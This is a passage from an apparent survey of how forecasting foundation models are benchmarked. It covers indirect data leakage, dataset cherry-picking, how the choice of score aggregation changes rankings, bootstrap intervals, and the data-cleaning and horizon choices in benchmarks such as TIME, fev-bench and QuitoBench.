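Meyer and colleagues expect large foundation models to be more susceptible to these leaks than their small transformer, because large models can memorize more and are more likely to have trained on something related to any given test. But a large model may see each series only rarely, whereas the tuned leaking models went over their training data 5 to 20 times. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, estimate that Chronos saw each day of the American rain-gauge records only about once in unaltered form during training, and about six times blended with other series.

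Yang and colleagues also tested how many times a model must be trained on related series before it benefits. They continued training six released models from four families on rain-gauge data. They held out certain series and added related ones to the training data a known number of times. Some of the added series were near copies with a correlation of 0.99, and others were blends in which the held-out series had a weight of 30 to 70 percent. They then checked whether each model improved more on the held-out series than on unrelated ones. The two TimesFM models did so after 40 exposures to near copies or 20 to blends. The Chronos, Moirai and Lag-Llama models showed no consistent gain after as many as 320 exposures, although a more sensitive test showed a weak effect of blends on Chronos.

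These conditions made memorization easier than in real pretraining, since the added series were 19 percent of the data and the models trained on them last. The results therefore don't show that indirect leakage has raised TimesFM's published scores. However, they show that a leak may help one model but not another, which can change the ranking in a benchmark.

The stock example also gives a different result over a longer period. In *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained five small models of the Chronos and TimesFM types from scratch on data up to the end of each successive year. For a forecast made in January 2010, for example, they compared a model trained on data to the end of 2009 with models trained to the end of 2010, 2011 and 2012, giving all of them the same past returns as input. When models trained only on American shares forecast 13 foreign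 stock markets, the leak was purely indirect, as in the DAX example. In the median market, models trained past the forecast date did worse than those trained only up to it for all 20 combinations of model and horizon. For the American market, they did worse in 18 of 20.

Chen and colleagues suggest that what a model learns from later years may fit earlier markets less well. Each yearly model was also trained independently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra data. When the training data covered shares from around the world, the median effect on American forecasts became a small gain.

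The stock results probably differ because Meyer and colleagues tested a single crash, while Chen and colleagues averaged over many years, most without a shock of that size. Indirect leakage is therefore a serious concern when one large event dominates the test period, and its effect is harder to predict in ordinary times. Chen and colleagues point out that a leak invalidates the test even when it makes forecasts worse, because the model still used information that nobody had on the forecast date.

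### Comparing the dates of the observations with the training dates

Benchmark builders often describe their data as fresh, which can mean newly published or newly observed. A model is unlikely to have trained on data that nobody had published before. But it may still have learned about the same months from other series, and only newly observed data prevent that. The Alipay data in QuitoBench, for example, were first published in 2026, but the test period is in 2023.

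Let $s$ be the date of the first value that the models must forecast, and $c_m$ the date of the last observation that developers used to train or tune model $m$. The test is free of both direct and indirect leakage if

$$s>\max_m c_m$$

The maximum is over all the models in the comparison. Developers often don't disclose $c_m$, but a model's release date is a safe substitute, since nobody can train a model on data recorded after its release. A test that starts before the release date may still be clean, because training usually ends some months earlier. The check goes as follows:

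1. Find out when the values in the test period were recorded. The dates of the paper and of the upload don't matter.
2. For each model, find the last date in its training and validation data, or use its release date.
3. If the test period starts after all of these dates, neither kind of leak is possible.
4. Otherwise, list the training series that cover the test months and ask whether they share a place, a market, customers or weather with the test series.
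5. Report the scores on affected datasets separately.

The fourth step requires judgement. Meyer and colleagues point out that the Monash archive has Melbourne weather data from 2010 to 2021 and Melbourne pedestrian counts with a test period in late April 2020. Moirai, Time-MoE, Sundial and Toto all use both datasets. Weather affects how many people go for a walk, but this overlap probably leaked little about the test period, because Melbourne was in lockdown that month and weather data don't reflect that.

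Qiao and colleagues call the TIME datasets fresh because earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used them, and they say the benchmark is free from data leakage. The table compares when five groups of recordings ended with when the 12 models that Qiao and colleagues tested were released. These recordings supply 42 of TIME's 98 tasks.

| Data in TIME | Tasks | Last observation | Models released in a later month, out of 12 |
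|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorophyll in Australian waters | 9 | January 2023 | 12 |
| Temperature and salinity in Australian waters | 12 | January 2024 | 12 |
| Ocean currents off Australia | 15 | August 2024 | 10 |
| Daily weather in Singapore | 3 | January 2025 | 8 |
| Air pollution in Singapore | 3 | May 2025 | 5 |

For 21 of these tasks, the recordings ended before any of the 12 models came out. Data that run up to late 2025 can also fail the check if the test period is long. TIME's oil prices run that late, but their test period of 717 trading days starts around the beginning of 2023, more than a year before the first of the models came out.

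None of this proves that the scores on TIME are inflated. Chlorophyll levels at one ocean station probably have little to do with any series in a public archive. Oil prices are a greater concern because they respond to the same events as many other economic series. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that data can leak through dependence over time even when no dataset appears twice, so their claim that TIME is free from leakage is too strong.

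### Two requirements and what they cost

Meyer and colleagues propose two requirements for a benchmark without leakage. Model developers should be free to choose their training data, while benchmark builders supply new test data. The whole test period should also come after the last training date of every model in the comparison, so the cutoff moves forward when a newer model joins.

They call both requirements necessary, but the second provides nearly all the protection against leaks. Test values later than all the training data cannot be in it, whatever the developers chose to include. The first requirement mainly settles who is responsible for preventing leaks. Under it, evaluators don't have to check private training mixtures, which is nearly impossible, and developers don't have to leave out useful data. The requirement's main drawback is that benchmark builders can no longer rely on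 public archives and must keep finding new data. It also makes a model's lead harder to explain, because the cause may be a better design or more training data. Researchers who want to compare designs still need a common training collection, such as the one that comes with GIFT-Eval.

The second requirement makes test periods short. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, ran a test of this kind on 13 forecasting methods, six of them pretrained. The forecasts start on 1 January 2026, which they say is after the release of every pretrained model. Only eight complete months of data existed when they ran the test, so they cut the horizon for monthly series from the usual 18 months to 8. They also made only one forecast per series, so an unusual start to 2026 would affect every result. They couldn't test yearly series at the M4 competition's six-year horizon without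 waiting until 2032.

When a newer model joins a leaderboard, the cutoff moves later, and the evaluator has to wait for new data and rerun all the older models on them, because scores from different periods are not comparable. Yang and colleagues scored a Chronos model on the same American rain gauges for 2010–2014 and for the period from June 2024, which lies after its training data. The model's loss was about 8 percent lower on the later period. Simple statistics of the rainfall, computed without any model, also differed between the periods. The later rain was apparently easier to forecast, so the change in a model's score from old data to new doesn't measure leakage. Live platforms avoid this problem by comparing models within one period.

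Even a test that meets both requirements can favour a model trained on data from the same field. Moghadasi and Ghaderi report that Wikipedia page views up to late 2023 were the largest part of TimesFM's training data. On page views from 2026, the TimesFM models averaged 0.53 places ahead of the Chronos models in a ranking of six. On data from four other fields, they led by only 0.09 places. The effect is modest, and TimesFM may be better at such series for some other reason.

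Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that benchmarks should hold back whole fields as well as dates, which would require developers to disclose what they trained on. Yang and colleagues doubt that familiarity with a field should count as leakage, since pretraining is meant to provide it. That familiarity is a real and lasting advantage for forecasting web traffic, but a high average score that depends heavily on Wikipedia data is a poor guide for someone who forecasts hospital admissions.

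## Measuring how much the ranking depends on the choice of datasets

Removing two datasets from a benchmark can change which model wins, even if the data is realistic and leak-free. Papers on new forecasting models typically test on three to six datasets, and the choice often follows a research group's habits. The N-BEATS paper used tourism data and the M3 and M4 series, while the paper on its successor, NHITS, used only long-horizon datasets. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) measures how far a researcher could favor a particular model by choosing which datasets to test on.

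### How many models could be made to look best

Roque and colleagues compared 13 models. Seven were classical methods, such as seasonal naive, ARIMA and exponential smoothing (ETS), which gives recent values more weight than old ones. The other six were neural networks: a plain recurrent network, TCN, DeepAR, NHITS, TiDE and Informer. Their text counts 13 datasets, but their table lists 14, with the yearly, quarterly and monthly parts of M3 and M4 counted separately. The 14 come from eight collections. For the score, they used the symmetric mean absolute percentage error:

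$$\mathrm{SMAPE}=\frac{200\%}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{|y_{T+h}-\hat y_{T+h}|}{|y_{T+h}|+|\hat y_{T+h}|}$$

For each model, they then looked for subsets of one to six datasets on which it ranked near the top. With four datasets, they could present six of the 13 models (46 percent) as the best and ten (77 percent) as among the top three. With three datasets, those counts rose to seven and twelve. Even with six datasets, ten models could reach the top three. They estimate that testing on six datasets instead of three cuts the risk of naming the wrong best model by about 40 percent.

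These figures describe the worst case. There are 1,001 ways to choose four datasets from 14, and a model counts as a possible winner if it leads on just one of those choices. A researcher who picks four datasets at random runs a smaller risk, which depends on the share of the 1,001 choices in which each model leads. But a field can come close to the worst case without dishonesty. If many teams each test on four datasets and publish only when their own model wins, the published comparisons will mostly use datasets that favour the team's model.

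The neural networks were the most sensitive to the choice of datasets. TCN and Informer ranked anywhere from first to last, depending on the dataset. A researcher who picked datasets selectively could present Informer as the best model on up to five of them, and TCN on up to six. DeepAR's rank also varied widely, though it was usually poor. NHITS and ETS had the best median ranks, and ETS's rank varied less, apart from one dataset on which it came twelfth.

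Some of this instability may have other causes. Brigato and colleagues found that tuning alone can reorder networks. SMAPE also behaves oddly on the M5 sales data, where many products sell nothing on many days. When the actual value is zero, any nonzero forecast gets the maximum error of 200 percent, whether it misses by a tenth of a unit or by ten. The study includes no foundation models, so it doesn't show whether they are as sensitive as TCN and Informer.

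### Three models on four datasets

An invented example shows how the winner can change. The table shows three models' errors on four datasets, each divided by seasonal naive's error, so lower is better. The last four columns combine these ratios in different ways.

| Model | Data 1 | Data 2 | Data 3 | Data 4 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Average rank | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
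| A | 0.70 | 0.75 | 1.40 | 0.90 | 0.938 | 0.902 | 1.75 | 62.5% |
| B | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.863 | 0.859 | 2.25 | 37.5% |
| C | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.808 | 0.797 | 2.00 | 50% |

C has the lowest geometric mean across all four datasets. A researcher who favours A can report only datasets 1 and 2, where A's mean is 0.725, against 0.790 for B and 0.875 for C. One who favours B can report only datasets 2 and 3, where B's mean is 0.861, against 0.890 for C and 1.025 for A. Neither would have to misstate a number to change the ranking.

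The winner can also change with the way results are combined, even if the datasets stay the same. By average rank over all four datasets, A comes first, because it has the lowest error on two datasets and the second-lowest on another. Its error on dataset 3 is 40 percent higher than seasonal naive's, but its rank there is the same as if it had narrowly come third.

### What each way of combining scores rewards

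The arithmetic mean of the ratios gives large failures a lot of weight. A model that matches the baseline has a ratio of 1, which can fall by at most 1 but can rise without limit. The result also depends on which model serves as the baseline. A model that halves the baseline's error on one dataset and doubles it on another seems 25 percent worse than the baseline, but if the two swap roles, the old baseline seems 25 percent worse. Averaging raw errors instead of ratios causes a bigger problem, because the series with the largest numbers dominate the result. Saqur and colleagues find this problem in published papers.

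The geometric mean gives the same ranking whatever the baseline, but it is sensitive to ratios near zero. If C's ratio on dataset 4 were 0.06 instead of 0.60, its geometric mean would fall from 0.797 to 0.448, so one dataset that C forecasts almost perfectly would outweigh the other three. Shchur and colleagues limit this effect by clipping the ratios in fev-bench.

Average rank and win rate both reward a model for placing well consistently and ignore the size of the differences. With $M$ models, a model's average rank $\bar R$ determines its win rate $W$:

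$$W=\frac{M-\bar R}{M-1}$$

For A, this gives (3 − 1.75)/2 = 0.625. The two measures therefore always rank models in the same order. Shchur and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry scores, the basis of Elo-style leaderboards, also give this order when every model runs on every task. In that case, showing all three measures on a leaderboard adds no information about the order.

Another weakness of rank-based measures is that adding or removing a weak model can change which strong model comes first. In the example, A leads C in average rank only because of how the two compare with B. Without B, A and C each win on two datasets and tie.

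Real leaderboards show the same disagreements. In the fev-bench paper's results for predicted distributions, TabPFN-TS has a higher skill than Toto 1.0 (41.5 percent, against 40.8) but a lower win rate (69.7 percent, against 72.4). In the results for single-number forecasts, TiRex has a slightly higher win rate than TimesFM 2.5 but a slightly lower skill. On TIME, VisionTS++ is eleventh of 12 by the geometric mean of its CRPS ratios but eighth by its average CRPS rank. Skill is better for estimating how much a model would reduce error, while win rate is better for judging how often it will beat a particular alternative, ideally with only those two models in the comparison.

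### Weighting by task or by variable

Evaluators also choose, sometimes without noticing, whether to weight tasks or variates equally. For their main ranking, Qiao and colleagues average a model's errors over all the variates in a task, divide by seasonal naive's average, and take the geometric mean of this ratio over TIME's 98 tasks. For their analysis of temporal patterns, they compute the ratio for each of the 6,625 variates and take the geometric mean over those. The three Azure cloud datasets have 4,677 variates but only three tasks, so they carry 3 percent of the weight in the main ranking and 71 percent in the analysis of temporal patterns.

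Qiao and colleagues found that the rankings differ, and they consider the right level of aggregation an open question. Their scores by variate cover groups, such as the half of the variates with the stronger trends and the half with the weaker ones. The geometric mean of the two halves gives a score for the whole benchmark:

| Model | MASE ratio by task | Place | MASE ratio by variate | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
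| Chronos-2 | 0.662 | 1 | 0.610 | 1 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.669 | 2 | 0.627 | 2 |
| TiRex | 0.683 | 3 | 0.652 | 4 |
| Toto | 0.698 | 4 | 0.661 | 5 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.703 | 5 | 0.650 | 3 |
| Sundial | 0.758 | 9 | 0.679 | 7 |

The top two models keep their places, while Moirai 2.0 and Sundial each move up two. The paper calls the rankings "significantly influenced" by the level, which is a little strong for this result, since Moirai 2.0 leads TiRex by only 0.002 when the variates are the units. But the change would matter to anyone choosing between the mid-ranked models.

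Counting by task gives 40 percent of the weight to the Australian ocean-monitoring system, and the other weighting is not neutral either. An evaluator can avoid both extremes by averaging within each source and then across sources.

### Resampling the datasets

An evaluator can measure how much a ranking depends on the datasets by recomputing it many times on different mixes of them. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws as many datasets as the benchmark has, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all.

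With four datasets, there are 4⁴ = 256 equally likely draws, few enough to check them all. By geometric mean, C leads in 158 of them (62 percent), A in 52 (20 percent) and B in 46 (18 percent). C's error is 7 percent lower than B's on the original four datasets, and the middle 95 percent of draws range from 26 percent lower to 11 percent higher. C is probably the best of the three on data like these, but four datasets are too few to be sure. This interval is also rough, because four datasets can't represent the variety of the field.

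Shchur and colleagues apply the same idea to fev-bench's 100 tasks. They draw 100 tasks with replacement, along with every model's errors on them, and repeat this 1,000 times. In each sample, they compute two measures for every pair of models, the first model's win rate (the share of tasks on which it beats the second) and its average reduction in error relative to the second. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each measure form a 95 percent interval. If the interval for the win rate excludes 50 percent, or the interval for the error reduction excludes zero, the advantage doesn't depend on the exact mix of tasks.

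Drawing whole rows ensures that both models are always compared on the same tasks. Intervals are given only for pairs of models because a single model's overall score can vary widely with the difficulty of the sampled tasks. Two models' separate intervals could therefore overlap even if one beat the other in every sample.

In their results, Chronos-2 was significantly better than every other model, but TiRex and TimesFM 2.5 were too close to separate. Other developers have started to use the intervals this way, which is more informative than reporting a leaderboard rank. *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026) reports that its model, iAmTime, performs about as well as Chronos-2 and one version of Toto 2.0, and consistently better than the other models in the comparison.

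The fev-bench intervals are probably too narrow, though, because the bootstrap treats all the tasks as independent when many are related. The ETT data supply four tasks, at four sampling rates. M5 supplies three, the retailer Favorita six, and one collection of cloud-monitoring data 15. If 100 tasks came in groups of four that always gave the same result, there would be only 25 independent tests, and the correct interval would be twice as wide. Resampling whole sources instead of single tasks would correct for this.

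The method has two other limits. Someone who compares one model with 28 equally good rivals should expect one or two of the intervals to show a difference by chance. Resampling also uses only the tasks already in the benchmark, so it can't show how the ranking would change on a field the benchmark leaves out.

Leaked tasks, meaning those a model trained on, also affect which tasks the ranking is based on. If each model skipped its own leaked tasks, models would be scored on different sets of tasks. If every model skipped any task that had leaked to one of them, the benchmark would shrink with each new submission. Shchur and colleagues instead replace a model's results on its leaked tasks with those of Chronos-Bolt, an older model that trained on none of the benchmark. An honest developer may lose little under this rule. The model t0-alpha, described in *t0* (2026), had eight leaked tasks,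 and the rule lowered its skill from 42.9 to 42.2 percent. For Moirai 2.0, however, the rule replaced 28 percent of the results, so its rank reflects its own performance less than its rivals' ranks reflect theirs.

For anyone running a comparison, the following procedure covers the main risks:

1. Before running any model, write down the datasets, horizons, score and combining rule, with the reason for each dataset. Publish the list with a date if possible.
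2. Run every model on every dataset, and report all the results. Decide beforehand how to score a model that crashes. Fev-bench gives it seasonal naive's score.
3. Group the tasks by source.
4. Draw sources with replacement 1,000 times, using the same draw for all models, and recompute the ranking each time.
5. Report the interval for each difference between leading models, and the share of draws in which each model comes first.
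6. Leave out one source at a time, and say whether the winner changes.
7. Repeat the ranking with another combining rule, such as win rate if the main one is skill.

Fixing the list of datasets in advance matters most, because no later calculation can correct for an undisclosed search through hundreds of subsets. In the example, leaving out dataset 4 puts B first, with a geometric mean of 0.840 against 0.876 for C. A reader who sees only the other three datasets can't know that the omission changed the ranking.

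### Whether a small subset can keep the full ranking

Running dozens of models on 100 tasks takes a lot of computation, so researchers want a few datasets that give nearly the same ranking. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (Gusev and Zaytsev, 2026) tests ways of choosing them. Its main test uses the published results of 35 methods on 112 time-series classification datasets, where a model assigns a label to a whole series. The paper also uses 30 recommender-system datasets and 57 language tasks, but no forecasting data.

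They describe each dataset by features that an evaluator can compute without running the models under comparison. One of their selection rules, called farthest-first, starts with the dataset least like the average, then repeatedly adds the one that differs most from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen. To test a rule, they applied it 200 times, each time to a random 80 percent of the datasets, and compared the ranking on the chosen subset with the ranking on all of them.

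For classification, the best rule reached an average Spearman correlation of 0.95 over the trials with only five datasets. The combinations of rules and features that reached 0.90 needed a median of five datasets to do so on average, but 11 to allow for an unlucky draw. Keeping the average model within 1.5 places of its true rank took a median of 11 datasets, or 18 with the same allowance. For recommender systems, the rules were hardly better than choosing datasets at random, and none reliably reached 0.90 with 20 datasets or fewer. Gusev and Zaytsev say this is because the features failed to capture what makes one recommender system better than another.

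A high correlation also doesn't mean that the subset finds the best model. With 35 models, if the true winner falls to third and the next two each move up a place, the Spearman correlation is still above 0.999. Gusev and Zaytsev also report mean reciprocal rank, which normally measures how close to the top a ranking puts the right answer. By this measure, the farthest-first rule with the best correlation did slightly worse than random choice for classification (11.21 against 11.39, where 18 is perfect) and clearly worse for language tasks (7.88 against 11.51).

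The nearest equivalent in forecasting is fev-bench-mini, a selection of 20 tasks that Shchur and colleagues say approximates the full benchmark's ranking. They recommend it for developing models and for testing the effect of removing a component. It is less suitable for deciding which model is best. The full benchmark includes these 20 tasks, so if developers tune on them, a fifth of the final test will no longer be new to the model.

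### Whether one overall ranking is worth having

Saqur and colleagues argue that overall rankings favour generalists. In their thought experiment, athletes are ranked across running, cricket, soccer and chess. With suitable weights, a fairly good all-rounder beats Usain Bolt and Magnus Carlsen, who are far better in their own disciplines.

They connect this with Stein's paradox, a result in statistics about estimating several unrelated quantities at once. Suppose the true values of four quantities are 0, 0, 0 and 2, and someone measures each once, with random error of variance 1. Using the measurements as the estimates gives an expected squared error of 1 for each, or 4 in total. Halving every measurement reduces the random part of each squared error to 0.25 but biases the last estimate by 1, adding 1 to its squared error. The expected squared errors are now 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 1.25, so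 the total has halved to 2, but the estimate of the fourth quantity has become worse.

Saqur and colleagues suggest that a foundation model may do something similar, because it learns from many series at once and pulls its forecasts toward typical behaviour. It could then rank first on average and still be a poor choice for an unusual series. This is an analogy, and their paper doesn't measure the effect. The QuitoBench results fit it, since Chronos-2 kept up with a network trained on the data when seasonality was strong and fell behind when it was weak. The argument is weaker for a company that must forecast thousands of different series with one model, because the company cares about something close to average error.

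The top of an overall ranking can also be fairly stable. When Shchur and colleagues gave equal weight to each field of application, or equal weight to each group of sampling rates, the order of models on fev-bench hardly changed. On TIME, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 held the first two places under both weightings.

The kind of data matters more below the top of the ranking and for users with special needs. In Qiao and colleagues' results, Toto ranked third on series whose statistical behaviour changes over time and sixth on stable ones. Covariates have an even larger effect. On the 42 fev-bench tasks with covariates that change over time, TabPFN-TS had a skill of 42.5 percent when it used them and 34.1 percent when it ignored them. A benchmark without such tasks would underrate it for a shop that plans its promotions in advance, and a benchmark full of them would overrate it for a user who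 has only past values. An overall ranking is therefore most useful for choosing a shortlist of models to compare on the tasks most like the user's own.

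## Collecting new series and setting the forecasting tasks

The ranking of forecasting methods can depend on how a team prepares its datasets as well as which ones it chooses. *Do Deep Learning Methods Improve Financial Forecasts?* (2026), a post from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, gives examples from market data, where researchers have to decide which securities count as tradable, what to do with stale prices and which years to include. Teams that decide differently build different datasets from the same raw source and can reach different conclusions.

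The TIME paper sets out nearly every such decision in order, which makes it a good case for seeing what each one costs.

### Choosing sources and deciding what qualifies

Qiao and colleagues collected TIME's 50 datasets from government portals, industrial and academic partners, open repositories and forecasting competitions. Anyone can compare a public dataset with the original file, but model developers can also train on it. Private data from a partner carry less risk of leakage, but outsiders can't check them.

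Some of the series are simulated or calculated rather than measured. Two datasets of deliveries and one of factory sensors, which supply 5 of the 98 tasks, come from simulations, so a model does well on them by learning rules that a programmer wrote. The data on American unemployment claims, for example, are calculated as four-week moving averages. Next week's average shares three of its four weeks with this week's, so the model's input already contains much of the answer for the first few steps. The same dataset begins in January 2022, so it omits the surge in claims at the start of the pandemic.

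Each dataset needed valid timestamps, a regular sampling rate and an application where someone would want a forecast. Qiao and colleagues dropped series that were too short for their sampling rate and variables that nobody needs to predict, such as the depth of a water-quality sensor. If a record was poor overall, they looked for a shorter, good-quality stretch within it. This produces clean data but favours the periods when the instruments worked.

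Without a check for regular sampling, *TempusBench* includes tasks that forecast the next entry in a list rather than a value a fixed time later. One treats the 541,909 rows of a British online shop's records as time steps, but each row is one line of an invoice. Another uses 517 rows from a record of forest fires, with one row per fire. TIME instead includes the shop's sales as 739 daily totals.

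### Repairing timestamps and filling gaps

Sensors often report a little early or late, or skip a reading. The TIME pipeline moves each reading to the nearest standard time, so in 15-minute data a 10:14 reading becomes the 10:15 reading. If a sensor's clock drifts by more than half an interval, its readings end up one step away from the correct time. The pipeline also adds a row for every missing time.

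The added rows need values, and each way of filling them can make the series easier to predict. Before testing a series, TIME's screening program copies the last known value forward. Where the test period is filled this way, a model that repeats the last value gets a perfect score. Xu and colleagues fill short gaps in Fidel-TS with a straight line between the readings on either side. If a reading of 10 is followed by two missing values and then 40, the line gives 20 and 30, so a forecast that starts inside the gap would receive inputs that reveal the coming rise.

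A safer rule is to fill gaps in the input with past values only and leave gaps in the test period out of the score. Xu and colleagues also fill the long gaps they label as downtime with zeros, so a model that can't take the label as input gets only a sudden drop in the data.

### Removing constant series and noise

TIME's program flags a variate if too many values are missing, or if the series is too short. It also flags near-constant series by two rules. The first applies if the five most frequent values make up at least half of the observations. The second applies if the normalized entropy is below 0.1:

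$$H=-\frac{\sum_v p_v\log p_v}{\log|\mathcal V|}$$

Here $p_v$ is the share of observations with value $v$, and $|\mathcal V|$ is the number of different values. $H$ is 0 if a series never changes and 1 if all its values are equally common. The second rule adds nothing to the first, because if the five most common values cover less than half of the observations, the numerator is at least $\log 10$. $H$ can then fall below 0.1 only in a series with more than ten billion different values.

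The first rule flags much more than dead sensors. Many shop products sell between zero and four units a day. Their sales series have at most five different values, so the rule always flags them, however regular the sales are.

In *This Time is Different*, Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues (2025) kept series of this kind in BOOM, a benchmark of software-monitoring data from Datadog, and had to change the scoring. A model's error can be zero on a nearly constant series, and a single zero makes the geometric mean of all scores zero. They therefore add a constant to every score before taking the mean and subtract it afterwards. With a constant of 1, scores of 0, 0.8 and 0.9 have a mean of 0.51 instead of 0. They score a few of the flattest series separately.

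The next filter looks for white noise, meaning values with no correlation over time. It uses the Ljung–Box test, which adds up the squared correlations $\hat\rho_k$ between values $k$ steps apart:

$$Q=n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\hat\rho_k^2}{n-k}$$

For pure noise, $Q$ averages about $m$. TIME runs the test with $m=10$ and $m=20$ and flags a series if neither result is significant at the 5 percent level. With $m=10$, a $Q$ below 18.3 is not significant.

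The result depends heavily on the length of the series. If neighbouring values have a true correlation of 0.1, a perfect model can cut the squared error by 1 percent. With 10,000 such values, $Q$ averages about 110 and the series passes easily. With 142 values, the length of TIME's quarterly commodity price series, $Q$ averages about 11.5, and the program will usually flag the series as noise even though it is equally predictable.

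Random walks also pass the test, because their neighbouring values are almost equal, which makes $Q$ very large. TIME's cryptocurrency and oil prices could pass for this reason. Daily returns on the same assets may fail even though their volatility is predictable, since volatile days tend to follow one another. A model that forecasts distributions could show real skill on these returns.

The filter also makes forecasting look easier than it is and leaves no way to test whether a model indicates when it can't predict something.

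### Extreme values and duplicated evidence

A faulty reading can distort every score, so TIME replaces extreme values. For each time point, it computes the median and interquartile range (IQR, the width of the middle half of the values) of a surrounding window. It treats any value more than nine IQRs from the median as an error and replaces it with the previous valid value. If a series has too many such values, TIME flags the whole series.

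Qiao and colleagues set the limit at nine IQRs from the median to keep genuine spikes. This is very cautious for bell-shaped data, where nine IQRs are about 12 standard deviations, but many series are not bell-shaped. Suppose a server's processor use has a median of 2.5 percent and an IQR of half a percentage point. The upper limit is then 7 percent, so a sudden jump to 60 percent counts as an error. That jump may be the one event the operator needed forecast, and removing it makes a model that never predicts jumps score better.

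An evaluator can't tell a faulty reading from a real event by its size alone. A water temperature of 900 degrees must be an error, but a tenfold rise in web traffic may be real. Physical limits, maintenance logs and a second sensor are better evidence. Without such evidence, the evaluator can keep the value, mark it and report scores with and without it.

Correlated series cause a different problem, because they count the same evidence several times. Suppose an evaluator compares two models on $N$ series, and the difference between the models' errors has a correlation of $\rho$ between any two of the series. The comparison is then worth only

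$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent series. TIME has 354 car parks in Singapore, all tested in the same week. With $\rho=0.1$, they are worth about 10 independent car parks, and with $\rho=0.5$ only 2.

TIME's program flags pairs of variates whose correlation exceeds a threshold, and people then decide what to do with them. Qiao and colleagues would remove near-identical car parks but keep economic indicators that move together, because those relationships are part of the forecasting problem. But the program only compares variates within the same dataset. TIME's hourly ocean datasets are averages of the same kind of minute-level records used in other TIME datasets, and no step in the pipeline compares the two.

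### Review by people and a language model

The program reports flagged series instead of deleting them. Qiao and colleagues gave each report to Gemini 3 Pro, Google's language model, with a description of the data. They asked the model whether the variable is worth forecasting, whether people in the field usually leave it out, and whether the flagged pattern could be normal, such as a seasonal shutdown. The model can recommend overruling the program, but people make the final decision.

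This kind of review can keep series that a statistical rule would wrongly remove, but it makes the dataset hard to reproduce. Someone who runs the same prompt on the same report may get a different answer, particularly after Google updates the model. Reviewers can also unintentionally favour series on which a particular forecasting model does well. It helps if they finish the review before anyone runs a forecasting model and publish the reason for each decision.

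### Setting the horizon from the use

The horizon should follow from the decision the forecast supports. Suppose a shop orders stock every Monday morning, and deliveries arrive on Thursday. Monday's order has to last from Thursday to the following Wednesday. If Monday is day 1, the shop needs forecasts for days 4 to 10. The task therefore has daily data, a horizon of 10 days, a new forecast every Monday and a score that covers only days 4 to 10. A year of test data gives 52 forecasts, and their scored days don't overlap.

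TIME goes part of the way towards this. It gives 24 datasets three horizons each and the other 26 only one, which makes 98 tasks. For car parks, the short horizon is 4 hours, for drivers who are already on their way. The medium one is a day and the long one a week, because parking follows a weekly routine. Monthly economic series usually have a horizon of a year. Gemini proposed horizons based on the sampling rate and the application, and was instructed not to go beyond what anyone can predict. The prompt includes an example for wind speed, where the limit is a week.

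A limit like this avoids tasks where every model does equally badly, but it relies on an assumption about what models can do. Scoring also covers every step up to the horizon, including steps that come too early for anyone to act on.

Long horizons also use up the test period quickly. Seven of TIME's tasks have only one or two test windows per series. The weekly car park task has one, so an unusual week in Singapore would affect every score. Qiao and colleagues aimed for test periods that cover full seasonal cycles. They mostly succeeded for daily and weekly cycles, but less so for yearly ones. The Finnish traffic test covers only December 2024. The Australian solar test runs from mid-December to March, so a model's score on it doesn't depend on how it handles winter.

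Other benchmarks set horizons by simpler rules. For hourly data, Xu and colleagues use a day, a week, two weeks and a month, which are easy to understand but not tied to any decision. Xue and colleagues use 48, 288 and 512 steps throughout QuitoBench, so the longest horizon is three and a half days for 10-minute data and three weeks for hourly data. The hourly test period is 552 hours, so the longest horizon has 41 starting points, and all the forecasts cover nearly the same three weeks.

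### Seven yes-or-no features

Once the data are clean, the builders need to know which kinds of series they have. Qiao and colleagues split each variate into a trend, a seasonal part and a remainder, and compute seven features:

| Feature | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Trend strength | How much the trend varies compared with the remainder |
| Trend linearity | The slope of the trend, after separating out its curvature |
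| Seasonality strength | How much the seasonal part varies compared with the remainder |
| Seasonality correlation | How similar the cycles are to one another |
| Remainder autocorrelation | Whether neighbouring values of the remainder are correlated |
| Complexity | Spectral entropy, which is high for noise |
| Stationarity | Whether a statistical test rejects a wandering level |

The last feature, stationarity, is already yes or no, and 16.6 percent of the variates are non-stationary. For each of the other six, a variate gets a 1 if its value is above the median for the whole benchmark and a 0 otherwise. This gives each variate one of 128 possible seven-digit codes, such as 1011001. Counting the variates with each code shows how much evidence the benchmark has for each pattern. An evaluator can also retrieve all variates with a given pattern, whatever dataset they come from, and rank the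 models on those alone.

Some combinations of features are bound to be rare. For example, seasonality strength and seasonality correlation have a correlation of 0.68 across the variates. If their joint distribution were bell-shaped, only about 13 percent of variates would combine strong seasonality with unstable cycles, compared with 25 percent if the features were independent.

The coding has three weaknesses. First, splitting at the median always labels half of the variates as strongly trending, even if all the trends are weak, so the codes can't show that a benchmark lacks trends altogether. Second, the Azure data dominate the variates, so "strong" mostly means strong for a cloud server. Third, trend linearity is a signed slope, so a straight, steep decline gets a 0, the same as a series with hardly any trend.

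To validate the features, Qiao and colleagues show that the two halves differ greatly on each one. Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, ranges from 1.54 to 2.98, and 0.8 usually counts as large. But splitting any bell-shaped set of numbers at its median gives a $d$ of about 2.65, even if the numbers are random. Evidence that the features matter has to come from the models' scores, which provide some. For example, Chronos-2 ranks first on stationary variates, while TimesFM 2.5 ranks first on non-stationary ones.

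QuitoBench's threshold of 0.4 is also arbitrary, but because it is fixed, a series keeps its label when someone adds new data, and empty categories are easy to see.

### Five other routes to new data

Other teams have looked elsewhere for new data. The financial benchmark in the table comes from *An Open Benchmark for Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Methods across Financial Markets*, an August 2026 working paper by Jeremiah Bejarano (Office of Financial Research) and colleagues.

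| Benchmark | Source | Size | Best results |
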